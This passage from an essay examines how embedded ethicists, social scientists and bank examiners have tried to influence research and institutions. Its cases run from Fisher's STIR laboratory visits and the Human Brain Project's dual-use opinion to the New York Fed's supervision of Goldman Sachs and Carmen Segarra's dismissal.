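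Balmer and Bulpin answer the complaint that such work produces mostly reflection. They argue that judging it by whether it improves a product repeats the assumption they wanted to escape, that ethics concerns what science makes and not how scientists work. Deciding who designs a sequence, or whose advice rules out an idea, is part of doing science. Reflection also takes time, which competitions and funders rarely allow, so Balmer and Bulpin call asking for a pause "a political act in itself". They accept that laboratories that benefit from unequal resources may not care.

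Critics doubted that Rabinow's approach could work while scientists had no financial or institutional reason to change. Balmer and Bulpin respond that climate change and the regulation of research that could be misused may give them a reason, but agree that scientists do not yet connect these with their daily work.

The reply is a good defense of studying how scientists work together, but it does not show that the studies affected the science. The water project is a better defense, because the sociologists watched how their colleagues made decisions and found an untested assumption that had helped determine which pipes and bacteria the team studied. An engineer could have used that finding if it had come in time. The sociologists had good access, a senior colleague on the grant and the freedom to publish criticism of their own project, but they describe no procedure that would have brought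 the finding to the engineers or required them to respond.

### One ethicist among many laboratories

In a more recent attempt, Varsha Aravind Paleri and Kristien Hens, ethicists at the University of Antwerp, spent four years studying the ethics of synthetic biology and worked within a large research consortium called POSSIBL. They had planned to include ethics from the beginning and at every stage. In *Imagining an ethics for synthetic biology* (2026), they report that formal meetings were not enough to win the scientists' trust. Conversations over lunch and in the corridor helped, and sometimes turned into joint work on a problem.

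They also ran a workshop with artists in which researchers handled fungi and discussed their responsibilities toward the organisms they used. They drew on the whole project to produce a guide for ethicists starting similar work. Their article is a short opinion piece and does not describe any experiment that the scientists changed as a result.

The consortium's one ethicist could not be in all of its many laboratories, which limited the contact that Aravind Paleri and Hens had found most useful. They think it unlikely that every laboratory could have an ethicist under current funding.

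## Ethicists and social scientists in individual laboratories

A consortium that cannot afford an ethicist in every laboratory could send a temporary visitor to each one. Erik Fisher, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, developed a method for such visits called Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR). For about twelve weeks, a social scientist or philosopher meets regularly with a few researchers and asks about decisions they are currently making.

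Fisher based the method on the 33 months he spent with a laboratory as a doctoral student at the University of Colorado. A 2003 federal law had called for nanotechnology research to include research on social and ethical concerns "insofar as possible", but did not explain how. Fisher thought the Human Genome Project's ethics program had been too far removed from the laboratory and that its comments came too late. He wanted to reach scientists during a project, when they could still adjust it.

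### The decision protocol

The visitor's main tool is a sheet of paper with four boxes, for opportunity, considerations, alternatives and outcome. Anthony Stavrianakis, in *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)*, gives the definitions that Fisher taught him and nine other doctoral researchers in 2009. An opportunity is any situation that calls for a decision, meaning a commitment to a course of action. Considerations are the factors that bear on the decision, alternatives are the available courses of action, and the outcome is the researcher's choice among them. The visitor and the researcher fill in the sheet together, and repeat the exercise as the work proceeds to see whether anything has changed. The visitor is supposed to draw out the researcher's own values without suggesting any.

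*Laboratory Engagements* (Fisher, 2008) works through an example from Colorado, where a doctoral student wanted to grow carbon nanotubes (microscopic cylinders of carbon) inside a very thin fiber. The opportunity was the question "Can we grow tubes in a fiber?" The considerations included the size and properties of the fiber, the experimental procedure, and the fact that nobody knew whether the result would have a use. Under alternatives, the student could at first think of only one catalyst to start the growth, an iron compound called ferrocene. The student later added "Maybe ferrofluid", referring to a liquid that contains magnetic particles. Ferrocene failed, but ferrofluid worked and became the catalyst in the student's 2007 dissertation.

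The discussion had started when the student remarked that ferrocene was "messy". According to Stavrianakis, the laboratory's director had specified only ferrocene, so the student needed reasons to depart from the plan. Over a few weeks of conversation, Fisher and the student found a replacement that was better for both the experiment and the environment. The student also changed the way materials were disposed of, modified the apparatus and wrote safety rules. Fisher measured greater awareness of health, safety and environmental issues in all three researchers he followed, but only this student changed any related practices.

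The failed experiment was a good reason to try another catalyst, so the environmental benefit may have mattered little to the choice. The student might also have thought of ferrofluid without Fisher. Still, the example shows how repeated questions can help someone notice an option that was not in the original plan.

### Thirty laboratories

NSF, which also funded the Berkeley center, paid for a larger study of whether other visitors could get similar results in much less time. *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012) describes the original design, in which ten doctoral students each visited two laboratories. Each student's two laboratories worked in similar fields but, with one exception, were in different countries or regions, so that the students could compare the pressures on each laboratory and its ability to respond. The project grew to 30 studies in 13 countries, covering nanotechnology, synthetic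 biology, neuroscience and other fields.

In his final report to NSF, Fisher wrote that researchers came to see their work differently in 93 percent of the studies. In 83 percent they deliberated more about values, and in 66 percent they changed a procedure or the direction of their research. The visitors could decide how much to use the four-box sheet. The 11 studies with frequent use all recorded a change in practice, as did most of the 11 with infrequent use. None of the eight studies that did not use the sheet recorded one.

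Most of the changes that Fisher and Guston described were small. After one visitor, Daan Schuurbiers, questioned a laboratory's safety practices in a talk, several people began wearing lab coats again. A genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients. An environmental engineering researcher dismissed a discussion about disposing of nanomaterials as "a waste of time", but soon stopped throwing them out with the municipal waste. The researcher also called a meeting on whether to treat them as hazardous, but the group could not settle the question.

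The dishwasher study was potentially more important to the public, because it concerned plates that people eat from. A British researcher was testing whether nanoparticles in detergent stick to plates. He had studied the wet part of the cycle and found none. The dry part came up while he and his visitor were filling in the sheet, and when he tested it the results were much more revealing. The method had therefore influenced which question he studied.

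Many researchers at first denied that they made decisions. The director of one laboratory told the visitor, Shannon Conley, "We don't really make decisions around here." At the end of an exercise with the sheet, a participant in the same study said, "I guess this really is a decision!" People who think they are only following a procedure have little reason to look for alternatives, which helps explain how such a simple exercise could have an effect.

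### Limits of the evidence

The difference between studies that used the sheet and those that did not is the best evidence for the method, but it has at least two other possible explanations. A visitor in a friendly laboratory, where people had time to talk, could fill in more sheets and also see more changes. The sheets also provided a running record of decisions, so visitors who used them were more likely to notice and record changes.

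The visitors recorded the effects of their own conversations, and the director of their project had invented the method. The laboratories had also agreed to host them. The study therefore shows that a visitor can prompt researchers to change small practices in a laboratory that is willing to host one, but not how often this would happen in a laboratory that had to accept a visitor.

A year and a half after Schuurbiers finished, the director of the second laboratory he had visited gave a more sober assessment, saying that some changes had "stuck" and others had not. The changes that lasted were the ones that fitted what the graduate student already wanted from the research.

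Stavrianakis, who had worked with Rabinow and Bennett, objected that the method limited visitors to helping scientists do what they already wanted to do. At a laboratory in Basel, he took out a blank sheet more than a hundred times. One researcher, Giovanni, was developing a cheaper way to produce an antibiotic. Drug companies were investing little in antibiotics, so Giovanni considered producing enough for clinical trials and then looking for a partner. He also considered approaching cosmetics companies, because the drug worked against acne. Stavrianakis was struck that Giovanni could move from a global health problem to acne without sensing a conflict. He typed up the sheet and gave Giovanni a copy, hoping to provoke more thought. About a week later, Giovanni told him he had a job with a large pharmaceutical company.

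Giovanni already understood his choices, so writing them down added little. A visitor who thought that an antibiotic project should not turn into an acne project had no box to write that in. Fisher had told the group that he wanted to "give the lie" to the idea that social scientists slow research down. That goal probably helped the visitors get into laboratories, but it also gave them a reason to avoid objections that would delay the work. Fisher saw this difficulty and wondered whether they were "simply doing the modern project better".

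Recent work has much the same problems of evidence. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* (Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn, 2026) describes using the method with early-career scientists on a large German project. Five joined, and one dropped out after five weeks for lack of time. Of the other four, one looked for ways to make a product cheaper and another started redistributing project money within a research group. A third had seen public communication as a drain on laboratory time, but by the twelfth week was determined to join the institute's open day. The study classifies this plan as "deliberate modulation", its term for an observable change in practice, although the participant had only promised to attend.

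The participants answered the same interview questions before and after twelve weeks of discussions about science and society, so they could probably guess which answers would please the interviewer. Yaddanapudi and colleagues acknowledge that the visitor may also introduce bias by steering the questions toward topics where she expects reflection. They also found it hard to separate the method's effects from ordinary professional development and did not measure whether the changes lasted.

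### Ana Viseu at Cornell

STIR's visitors came on an outside grant and usually left after about three months. Ana Viseu was the in-house social scientist at the Cornell NanoScale Facility from 2004 to 2007, and she was more dependent on her host because the facility paid her salary. The facility lets outside researchers use a cleanroom with equipment worth about $100 million, and it also led a national network of such sites. NSF had asked applicants for the network to describe how they would deal with social and ethical issues, and Cornell's proposal promised to embed social scientists.

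Viseu writes in *Caring for nanotechnology* (2015) that institutions want social scientists embedded in laboratories to "observe but not disturb". At her interview, the facility's director asked her to name the social implications of nanotechnology. She replied that nobody could answer without further study, and her refusal to give a list remained a sore point. The director was delighted when she later spent a night in the cleanroom learning to make nanoscale structures, and he planned to include the visit as outreach in the facility's annual review. She concluded that he valued her mainly as a sympathetic member of the public who was willing to learn.

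The director was less pleased when Viseu tried to teach. She and her faculty adviser sent 81 summer students two readings, one about the politics and diplomacy of laboratory work. The director came to her desk to say he disliked the readings, and compared them to teaching "the language of math" instead of teaching that two plus two equals four. Viseu acknowledges that he may simply have preferred practical examples.

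Difficult language can't explain why Viseu's colleagues resisted a suggestion she made at a later staff meeting about training videos for the cleanroom machines. She proposed asking the people who used the machines what they found difficult, which was practical, concerned safety and required no social theory to understand. After a silence, a colleague said there were "so many problems with that", and the manager offered to consult users who were "accommodating". This would have missed the users who were having trouble and might cause accidents.

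The facility wanted her to build an online database of publications on nanotechnology's social and ethical issues. She objected that other groups were already building better ones, but the managers insisted, and they featured the database prominently in their annual reports to NSF. A database's growth is easy to measure, unlike the progress of a slow study of how a laboratory works. Shortly before leaving, she asked for a copy of the original grant proposal, and both the facility and the NSF program officer refused. But the managers had apparently been satisfied with her work, because they asked her to stay another six months.

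Viseu attended the staff meetings and could enter the cleanroom, but she had no control over what counted as her job, and nobody had to act on her advice. She was marginalized, and the facility also co-opted her to some extent by using her presence and her database to show its commitment to responsible development.

This is one person's account of a former employer, and she notes that being a young woman without tenure weakened her position. But she reports that many others, mainly women, told her similar stories after her talks. She waited years to publish, until she thought it was safe for her career and her former colleagues. She writes that social scientists who consider their placements failures mostly describe them at conferences, not in print. If so, the published record may overstate how well embedding works.

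Viseu proposes hiring teams of social scientists instead of one or two, keeping their funding out of the host's control, letting them define their own work, and having other social scientists evaluate it. She also suggests returning to something like the genome program's separate grants, with more autonomy, because that program funded important critical scholarship despite its faults. STIR's designers considered the program's distance from the laboratory its main weakness, but Viseu came to value some distance after spending three years inside a laboratory.

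### Embedded ethics in medical AI

In 2020 Stuart McLennan and colleagues proposed that teams developing medical AI include ethicists throughout the process. They called the approach "embedded ethics", a name that some universities also use for ethics lessons in computer science courses. In a fuller version of the proposal, *Embedded ethics* (2022), they recommend regular formal or informal exchanges in which ethicists and developers identify and work on problems together. These ethicists may recommend a course of action, which a STIR visitor is not supposed to do.

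*Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2024) describes seven projects since a pilot at the Technical University of Munich in 2019 and presents nine methods. At the start, the embedded researcher works out who has an interest in the technology, reviews the literature, and agrees with colleagues on what her role involves. During development, she observes the team, interviews its members, holds focus groups, interviews patients and other affected people, and checks data for bias. She then takes the findings to workshops and publishes jointly with the engineers and doctors. Rabinow's group at Berkeley had no early agreement of this kind about its role.

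Several of the Munich projects produced concrete results. In one on AI for dermatology and radiology, workshops led the team to publish a model card, a short document describing a model's intended uses and limits. In another, researchers tested software that looks for abnormalities in chest X-rays and found that the gap in performance between men and women was wider among old patients than young ones, which put old women at a particular disadvantage. In a robotics project, nursing students suggested uses for the robots that the research team had not considered.

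The bias test is the strongest of these results because other researchers can repeat it without relying on the ethicists' opinion of their own usefulness. Computer scientists could have run a similar test alone, but assigning the task to an embedded researcher makes it more likely to be done. In a neurotechnology project, observations of researchers and their patients showed that brain implant trials needed exit plans, because it was unclear who would maintain the devices after a trial ended. Willem and colleagues identify who should write these plans but do not report that anyone adopted one.

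In another project, an ethicist, a doctor and two software engineers built a program to assist with moral dilemmas in hospitals. The team made sure the program accounted for a patient's quality of life after treatment as well as life expectancy. The ethicist had far more influence over the program than Viseu had over a training video but, as one of its designers, was poorly placed to ask whether hospitals should use such a program at all.

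In *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care* (2025), ethicists on a European cancer-care project describe their own work, which includes attending scientific meetings, training colleagues and helping with problems as they come up. They defend the embedded role because general principles for medical AI already exist, and the difficulty is in applying them and making trade-offs. But they warn that an ethicist so close to the research may neglect more fundamental questions, such as the growing influence of large technology companies on health care.

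Demand for such ethicists seems to be growing. *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (2026) reports that medical AI developers in focus groups wanted bioethicists on their research teams. The role can also last much longer than a STIR visit. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* (2026) mentions that the Center for Neurotechnology, a research center, included an ethics team in its work for ten years. Technology companies have also hired ethicists into their engineering teams, according to *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2023), although the practice has not usually been called embedded ethics.

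### The size of the decisions

These visitors and ethicists mostly influenced decisions that a single researcher or small team could make without asking anyone else, such as those about a catalyst, a lab coat, the next test to run, or the variables in a piece of software. The largest decision in the STIR studies came up when a philosopher, Federica Lucivero, told an American laboratory that it was using two contradictory visions to justify its research. The director acknowledged a possible tension and suggested that it might be nearly time to reconsider the agenda. Fisher and Guston do not say whether the group did so.

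Fisher, Viseu and the Munich group report no project that stopped because of an embedded visitor or ethicist. The nearest case is a student in one of Schuurbiers's studies who decided not to clone a human gene because "where it comes from is a bit ethical". The experiment went ahead with a mouse gene instead. In Colorado, Fisher credited his discussions with having "salvaged" a research project.

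This is weak evidence of how the method would work on dangerous research, since few people would have wanted to stop a study of nanotubes or dishwasher detergent. But STIR left every decision to the researchers, and a visitor who persuaded one laboratory to abandon its work would have had trouble getting into the next. To stop a project over the researchers' objections, a visitor would have needed authority over it or a funder required to consider her concerns, and Fisher's method provided neither.

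## The ethics and society program of the Human Brain Project

Fisher's visitors could question a researcher at the bench but had no regular way to reach the people who ran a research program. The ethicists in the Human Brain Project could send formal opinions to its governing boards, and ethics and society was one of the project's twelve original divisions. The European Union project ran from 2013 to 2023 and involved about 500 scientists and engineers at more than 100 institutions in some 20 countries. They developed databases, brain simulations and other computing tools for neuroscience, along with robots and computer chips modeled on the brain.

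Neuroscientists helped plan the division. At a preparatory meeting in 2010, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Yadin Dudai listed problems the project would face, including public fear of intrusion into people's minds and misuse by governments, armies or companies. Changeux led the division with the philosopher Kathinka Evers. In their preface to *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (Bitsch, 2023), they recall that many scientists still thought other people should deal with ethical concerns and pay for that work. Some of the division's social scientists also wanted to improve on the Human Genome Project's ethics program, which was reputed to have had no visible effect on the science. That reputation was a little unfair, because the program helped change how the genome project recruited DNA donors.

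The European Commission's policy of promoting "responsible research and innovation" doesn't fully explain why the Human Brain Project had an ethics division. In 2013 the Commission launched a second project of the same kind, on the material graphene, but that project had no ethics division. Instead, a team of nanoscientists studied graphene's risks to health and the environment. The founders of the brain project evidently chose to do more than the Commission required, although brain research also raises more obvious ethical questions than graphene research does.

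Ethicists were part of the Human Brain Project from the start, but several of its simulation and computing efforts dated from 2005. The main directions of that work were set before the ethicists could advise on it.

### Money and mechanisms

The EU contributed about €400 million to the Human Brain Project, which the press called a billion-euro project. *Experimentation, learning, and dialogue* (Ulnicane, Mahfoud and Salles, 2023) puts the share for ethics and society at 4 to 5 percent, which would be €16 million to €20 million over ten years. EBRAINS, the research infrastructure that grew out of the project, gives 3 to 5 percent. In the first 30 months, the ethics and society division received €3 million, while the core project cost €72.5 million. Stahl, Akintoye and colleagues (2021) write in *From Responsible Research and Innovation to responsibility by design* that they know of no other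 single project that has spent as much on responsible research and innovation.

Part of the money paid for a Foresight Lab at King's College London. *Looking Back on the Human Brain Project's Foresight Lab 2013-2020* (Aicardi, Datta Burton and colleagues, 2023) describes how the lab built on earlier work with synthetic biologists. The lab's staff interviewed scientists, wrote short fictional scenarios set three to ten years ahead, and discussed them at workshops. In their first report, they examined a plan to link hospitals' patient records and search them for patterns that might identify brain diseases. They recommended a formal assessment of the privacy risks and contact with patient groups, and the division included both in its later data protection plan.

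The Danish Board of Technology, a foundation that organizes public debates about science, ran the consultations. Three large consultations reached more than 3,300 people in the first seven years. Stahl and colleagues found it hard to trace what happened to any particular recommendation in the project's working groups.

A separate compliance team wrote standard procedures and kept records showing that laboratories had approval for research on patients and animals. The review boards at each university still had to approve the experiments.

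Each scientific division also named one or more of its own researchers, engineers or managers as Ethics Rapporteurs. Once a year the rapporteurs summarized their division's ethical issues in a one-pager, then discussed it with the division's leaders, the ethics team and an independent Ethics Advisory Board. The Human Brain Project's *Overview of ethical issues across the HBP* collects the issues they identified in the project's final phase. The rapporteurs knew the science well, but they had other jobs and limited time for this one.

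CORDIS, the Commission's research news service, reports that people could raise ethical issues through both formal and informal channels. One formal channel was the Point of Registration, a register where people inside or outside the project could file a concern. A register may reveal a problem that a rapporteur has missed or would rather not mention, but only if somebody reports it. Stahl and colleagues do not mention the register in the lessons they drew from eight years of work.

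The division's most formal tool was the opinion, a public document with recommendations for the project's leaders and others. The division published three opinions, on data protection, dual use and artificial intelligence. Under the procedure it developed, a governing board would decide whether to adopt the recommendations, and the ethics managers would help monitor the results. Rabinow's group at Berkeley had nothing comparable.

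In response to the first opinion, in 2017, the project's management approved a data governance group, a policy manual and the post of data protection officer. But Stahl and colleagues say a strict new EU privacy law, which was about to take effect, made it possible to find resources for the post. The opinion and the law probably both contributed.

### The revolt of 2014

In July 2014, nine months after the launch, several hundred scientists signed an open letter to the Commission demanding changes. Critics doubted that the project could simulate a human brain within ten years, as promised. Many feared it would take money from other neuroscience, and some objected that the same people controlled both its science and its management. A mediation process and the Commission's first annual review led to a new structure that separated the two roles. The project also brought back a division for cognitive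 neuroscience and gave the Commission and national funders more say.

The pressure for these changes came from neuroscientists who appealed to the funder in public, and many of them had no position in the project to lose. There is no sign that the ethics program helped force the changes, although its philosophers were studying what it means to "simulate" a brain, a question close to the center of the dispute.

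The program had more responsibilities after the crisis. The Commission's reviewers wanted stronger oversight of legal and ethical compliance, so one member became ethics manager for the whole project. Two advisory committees merged into the Ethics Advisory Board. Some of the social scientists worried that researchers who saw them as inspectors might stop speaking freely, so they tried to keep their informal conversations separate from the audits.

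The Foresight Lab also helped the project reconcile with its critics. A doctoral student connected with the lab was doing fieldwork in one of the main simulation laboratories, where the scientists had come to trust the group. They invited the student and a colleague to a closed workshop for brain modelers. The Foresight Lab then organized a larger meeting in Switzerland, where modelers from outside the project could say what they disliked about it. One participant described a fear that the project wanted "one model to rule them all".

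Members of the lab later listed the reduced hostility among their achievements. The meeting was useful, and the scientists invited them back, which is good evidence of trust. But the lab was helping its host win over opponents, and critics who do much of that work risk being co-opted. The risk here was modest because the mediation had already changed the project's management and scientific focus.

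### The opinion on dual use

Work on the second opinion began in 2015. EU rules required the research to focus exclusively on civil applications. But *The governance of dual-use research in the EU* (Ulnicane, 2020) explains that the rules allowed military partners to take part and results that armies could use. The Commission took its definition of dual use from export controls, which cover goods, software and technologies with both civilian and military uses. A scientist doing basic research could easily conclude that the definition did not apply.

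The ethics team thought this was too narrow. It wanted researchers to consider harmful political, security and intelligence uses as well as military ones. Its examples included software for detecting targets and technologies for manipulating people's emotions. It also counted research as "of concern" if the researchers did not consider such uses responsibly.

To prepare the opinion, the team wrote background reports and held seminars with experts. The Danish Board of Technology's *Citizens consulted on how to deal with possible dual use of HBP research* describes online surveys and workshops with 2,289 people in 12 countries. In 2017 and 2018 the team also ran workshops, each with about twenty people, at laboratories whose work seemed most likely to raise concerns. It worked mainly with doctoral students and early-career researchers because they did most of the laboratory work.

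The participants read a draft of the opinion in advance and then discussed invented scenarios. The scientists had suggested using science fiction, and the organizers kept the stories close enough to the laboratory's work to be uncomfortable. The organizers promised not to publish what people said. Ulnicane and colleagues report that the teams later changed how their yearly self-assessments described the possible effects of their research.

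Many researchers at the workshops worried that security could conflict with the project's commitment to open science. If anyone can use a tool, its makers cannot easily control how it is used. Research Professional News led with this problem when it reported on the opinion, which appeared on December 21, 2018.

The project's governing bodies approved the opinion, and one of them, the Directorate, created a Dual-Use Working Group the same month. The Danish Board of Technology's *Responsible use of brain research and super computing technologies* describes the group as a consequence of the opinion. Its mandate was to carry out the recommendations, so the opinion's influence is unusually clear at this point. The recommendations themselves had mixed results:

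| Recommendation | Addressed to | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Assess research for dual-use concerns | The project | The working group added the subject to the rapporteurs' one-pagers and yearly meetings |
| Teach researchers about dual use | The project | The ethics team gave lectures and workshops and recorded online lessons |
| Ensure responsible use of data and services | The project | The working group was to help prepare EBRAINS for this, but Ulnicane and colleagues describe no specific rule |
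| Consider conditions for working with institutions that receive military funding | The project | Ulnicane and colleagues report no such conditions |
| Look beyond researchers' stated intentions, and create a body to oversee sensitive EU-funded research | The EU | Ulnicane reports no new body, and in 2020 was still urging the EU to broaden its definition |

The two recommendations that the project clearly carried out were the easiest for its scientists to accept. Restrictions on partners or users could have made a laboratory lose a collaboration.

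The working group, which Ulnicane co-chaired, met for about an hour every two months, usually with around 15 people, most of them Ethics Rapporteurs. The group chose this "light" approach to avoid overloading the rapporteurs, but Ulnicane and colleagues admit that it limited how deeply members could explore the issues.

The rapporteurs chose their own methods for the self-assessments. Some surveyed their colleagues, some raised the subject at meetings, and others had to do most of the thinking alone. Survey respondents who took dual use to mean military use predictably said that their research had none. Other researchers replied that any harm was remote, or that anything can be misused. Ulnicane and colleagues suspect that some were worried that an honest discussion would harm their own research.

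Scientists and managers asked for a checklist, but the group refused. Its members argued that nobody can list the dangers of early-stage research in advance, so researchers have to keep discussing them. This is reasonable, but without a checklist it was hard to say when a laboratory had done too little. Effects on the project's procedures are well documented, but any effect on the science is not. Ulnicane and colleagues mention no experiment that anyone redesigned, delayed or stopped because of the opinion.

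The opinions also met resistance. Stahl and colleagues report that some scientists questioned whether the ethics team had a mandate to make recommendations to the project, and whether its opinions should be public. For both dual use and artificial intelligence, the governing bodies proposed that scientists and ethicists work on the follow-up together. This gave the scientists a reason to take part, but it also meant that they did much of the assessment of their own work.

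### Evaluations by insiders and outsiders

Most of what is known about the program comes from people who worked in it. Stahl was the project's ethics director, and Ulnicane, Mahfoud and Salles helped develop the approach to dual use that they describe. Their accounts are most persuasive where they admit problems.

Stahl and colleagues admit to several problems with the program. Compliance tended to dominate because the urgency of a privacy law was easier to explain than that of a possible misuse twenty years away. The team could count papers, workshops and approvals, but could not show that the project's culture had changed. Its members disagreed about what responsible research and innovation meant. Scientists told the team that it overlooked what they saw as ethical problems, such as excessive bureaucracy and a lack of openness about how leaders made decisions.

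Their broadest criticism is that such programs usually start after the main decisions have been made and can then only "legitimise and shape these initiatives on the margins". They also warn that ethicists working inside a project may lose critical distance, and that the project may use them to justify scientifically risky work. They do not say that either happened.

The main skeptical outside assessment is Maasen's *Human brain project* (2018), which compared the claims of responsible research and innovation with its practice. Maasen concluded that the project had reduced responsible research and innovation mainly to "ethics management" in the service of big science, and had hardly integrated it into research or public debate.

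Maasen relied on public material, so she could not have seen the confidential workshops or the informal contacts that the social scientists valued most. She also published three months before the working group began. But Stahl and colleagues largely confirm her point about compliance, and nobody outside the program can check what the workshops achieved, because their organizers promised confidentiality.

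Three other outsiders, neurotechnology experts quoted by Ulnicane, were kinder and called one of the dual-use seminars a promising first step. The project presented the dual-use work as one of its scientific achievements. This shows that the leadership valued the work, but also that it could use its critics' work to improve its own image.

Members of the Foresight Lab pointed out early on that the project had made no plans for a proper archive. Historians may therefore find it hard to check the insiders' accounts.

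### After the funding ended

The project started preparing for its end in 2020, when it reorganized around EBRAINS, a permanent set of data and computing services for brain researchers. Philosophers and ethicists moved into the scientific teams, while a smaller central group kept responsibility for work across the project. Changeux and Evers present this as a sign of success. The central group's main task was to make sure EBRAINS adopted what the program had developed.

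Stahl and colleagues expected some parts of the program to survive more easily than others. EBRAINS would depend on member states for its core funding, but it would have to meet legal duties on data protection and research ethics whatever its budget. No law required it to keep a foresight team or consult thousands of citizens.

The program left EBRAINS a written vision for socially beneficial development, a system for governing data, and a set of training materials. One of the training materials, *Dual Use of Concern and Misuse*, is an online tool that uses the opinion's broad definition and helps researchers look for harmful uses of their own work. It could reach far more people than the laboratory workshops did, but only those who choose to open it. It can't replace the yearly meeting where rapporteurs had to discuss their answers with someone from outside their division.

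## Resident bank examiners

Bank examiners have legal powers that the Human Brain Project's ethicists lacked, including the power to compel a bank to hand over internal records. Anthropic and its chief executive have compared resident evaluators to these examiners, so it matters whether legal authority protects an overseer from the pressures that weakened embedded ethicists. The most detailed public evidence comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Examiners work under strict confidentiality, but an internal review and many hours of secretly recorded conversations got out of the New York Fed.

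### What examiners can demand

Three federal agencies supervise most American banking. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) oversees the holding companies that own the largest banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises nationally chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises many state-chartered ones. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, says the OCC has more than 3,000 examiners and the Fed has over 2,300. It also says that all large banks have resident examiners and that the very largest have hundreds. The figure of hundreds may be high, because the group calls it anecdotal and thinks banks are examined too much.

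Teams from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) work at a large bank throughout the year. According to *Risk-Focused Bank Examinations*, a federal audit from 2000, these teams reported to deputy comptrollers in Washington. They meet with the bank's officials, read its management reports and test its controls. Their conclusions contribute to confidential ratings, and a poor rating can delay a merger. When examiners want the bank to correct something, they usually send a formal letter listing "matters requiring attention", and the bank has to respond.

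If the bank doesn't fix the problem, the agency can fine it, impose a public order or, in some cases, remove its directors and officers. Anyone who corruptly obstructs a federal examination, or lies in order to deceive an examiner, commits a crime.

Under these terms, examiners have far better access than embedded ethicists have had, and someone must respond to them. But examiners have less freedom to publish than most of the ethicists did. The secrecy is meant to prevent bank runs, which can start when news gets out that a bank is in trouble. It also means that outsiders can seldom tell whether the examiners missed a problem or found it and did not act on it.

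The agencies also depend partly on the banks for funding. The OCC, for instance, gets most of its money from fees paid by the banks it supervises, and a bank can leave its supervision by changing its charter. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, warns in its summary *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019) that such funding can pressure a regulator to attract and keep banks.

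### David Beim's review of the New York Fed

In the spring of 2009, William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, asked an outsider, David Beim, to find out why the bank had failed to see the financial crisis coming. Beim was a finance professor at Columbia University and a former banker. The investigative news organization ProPublica later reported that Dudley gave him eight senior staff members to help and let him ask anyone anything, on condition that the results stay secret. The team interviewed dozens of employees. Beim thought the secrecy made the team bolder, because nobody had to worry about exposure.

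Beim's 27-page report described examiners who were afraid to contradict their bosses. Managers passed findings through layers of review until everyone could agree on them, which weakened the findings considerably. "Relationship managers" stationed at the banks controlled other examiners' access and, some colleagues thought, protected the banks. One supervisor told the team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to remove that remark, but he refused.

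Beim also learned that Fed officials had noticed risk building up before the crisis and had sat through long presentations about it. The meetings ended without anyone deciding what to do next, a problem that more access to the banks would not have solved.

The review relied on interviews conducted after a disaster, when employees had good reason to blame their superiors. Phrases such as "a number of people believe" also don't show how widespread the deference was. Still, the findings are more credible because the New York Fed's own senior staff helped produce the report, which was embarrassing to the New York Fed and never meant for publication.

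Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up, even at the risk of getting "disruptive personalities", and rating employees partly on their willingness to contradict the boss. Dudley thanked him but never spoke to him about the report again. The congressional commission investigating the financial crisis released the report in 2011 among hundreds of other documents, and almost nobody noticed it.

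### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

The New York Fed did reorganize, and began placing specialists in particular risks inside the largest banks. Previously, the relationship managers had called them in when needed. One of the new specialists was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years of experience helping banks follow the rules. She started on October 31, 2011, and went to Goldman Sachs. Her manager was Johnathon Kim, but she also had to answer to Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team at Goldman and had been one of the employees helping Beim.

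In January 2012 Goldman emailed the team late on a Friday about a deal with Banco Santander, a Spanish bank that needed to meet new capital requirements. Goldman would take some of Santander's shares in its Brazilian subsidiary and return them a few years later, which would reduce the capital Santander had to hold. Silva put Goldman's fee at $40 million. The deal closed that Sunday.

Silva thought the deal "legal but shady", but the New York Fed's general counsel had warned him against asserting powers the Fed did not have. Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to get a "no objection" from the New York Fed. A Goldman executive said the clause was only for the firm's benefit, and the examiners moved on. Afterwards, one of them worried that pushing too hard might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future.

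That worry suggests that examiners depend on a bank to volunteer information, even when they have legal access to it. A bank has to answer an examiner's questions, but the examiner has to know what to ask, and the team knew about this deal because Goldman had told them. The deal did appear to be legal, though, and the team may have held back as much because of the general counsel's view of the law as out of any sympathy for Goldman.

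Segarra's main assignment was to find out whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest as of November 1, 2011. The question had become pressing because Goldman had advised the energy company El Paso on its sale to Kinder Morgan while owning a $4 billion stake in Kinder Morgan. The standard was SR 08-08, a Fed letter that called for firm-wide programs to manage such risks.

ProPublica's *High-Level Fed Committee Overruled Carmen Segarra's Finding on Goldman* sets out her evidence in detail:

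- Goldman executives told her that the firm had no single policy on conflicts. They also said that it gave employees no definition or examples, because it wanted bankers to refer possible conflicts to a central group.
- Two of Goldman's six divisions had new policies dated December 2011, a month too late for her test, and a third was still finishing its own.
- Morgan Stanley, the bank that the New York Fed normally compared with Goldman, had a global policy with definitions, responsibilities and 20 examples.

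In March 2012 she presented her conclusion to the legal specialists stationed at other large banks. She and another examiner who attended say the group agreed. In May, a colleague at Goldman pointed out that the firm's code of conduct, posted on its website, had a section on conflicts of interest. Silva told Segarra that her finding was not credible.

The code dealt with employees' personal interests and gave no guidance on conflicts arising from the firm's own deals. Segarra therefore had a strong case that Goldman lacked the kind of policy the Fed's letter described. Silva attacked the blunter claim that Goldman had no policy at all, which was much easier to dispute. He proposed saying that Goldman had "basic pieces of a policy" and needed to improve it dramatically. Goldman might have had to do much the same work under either wording. Segarra said that her superiors could overrule her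 once she had submitted the finding, but she would not change it herself.

### The dismissal and the lawsuit

Silva dismissed her on May 23, 2012, about a week after that argument. He told her that the New York Fed had lost confidence in her because she substituted her own judgment "for everyone else's". The New York Fed says that it dismissed her "entirely on performance grounds" and not because of her findings.

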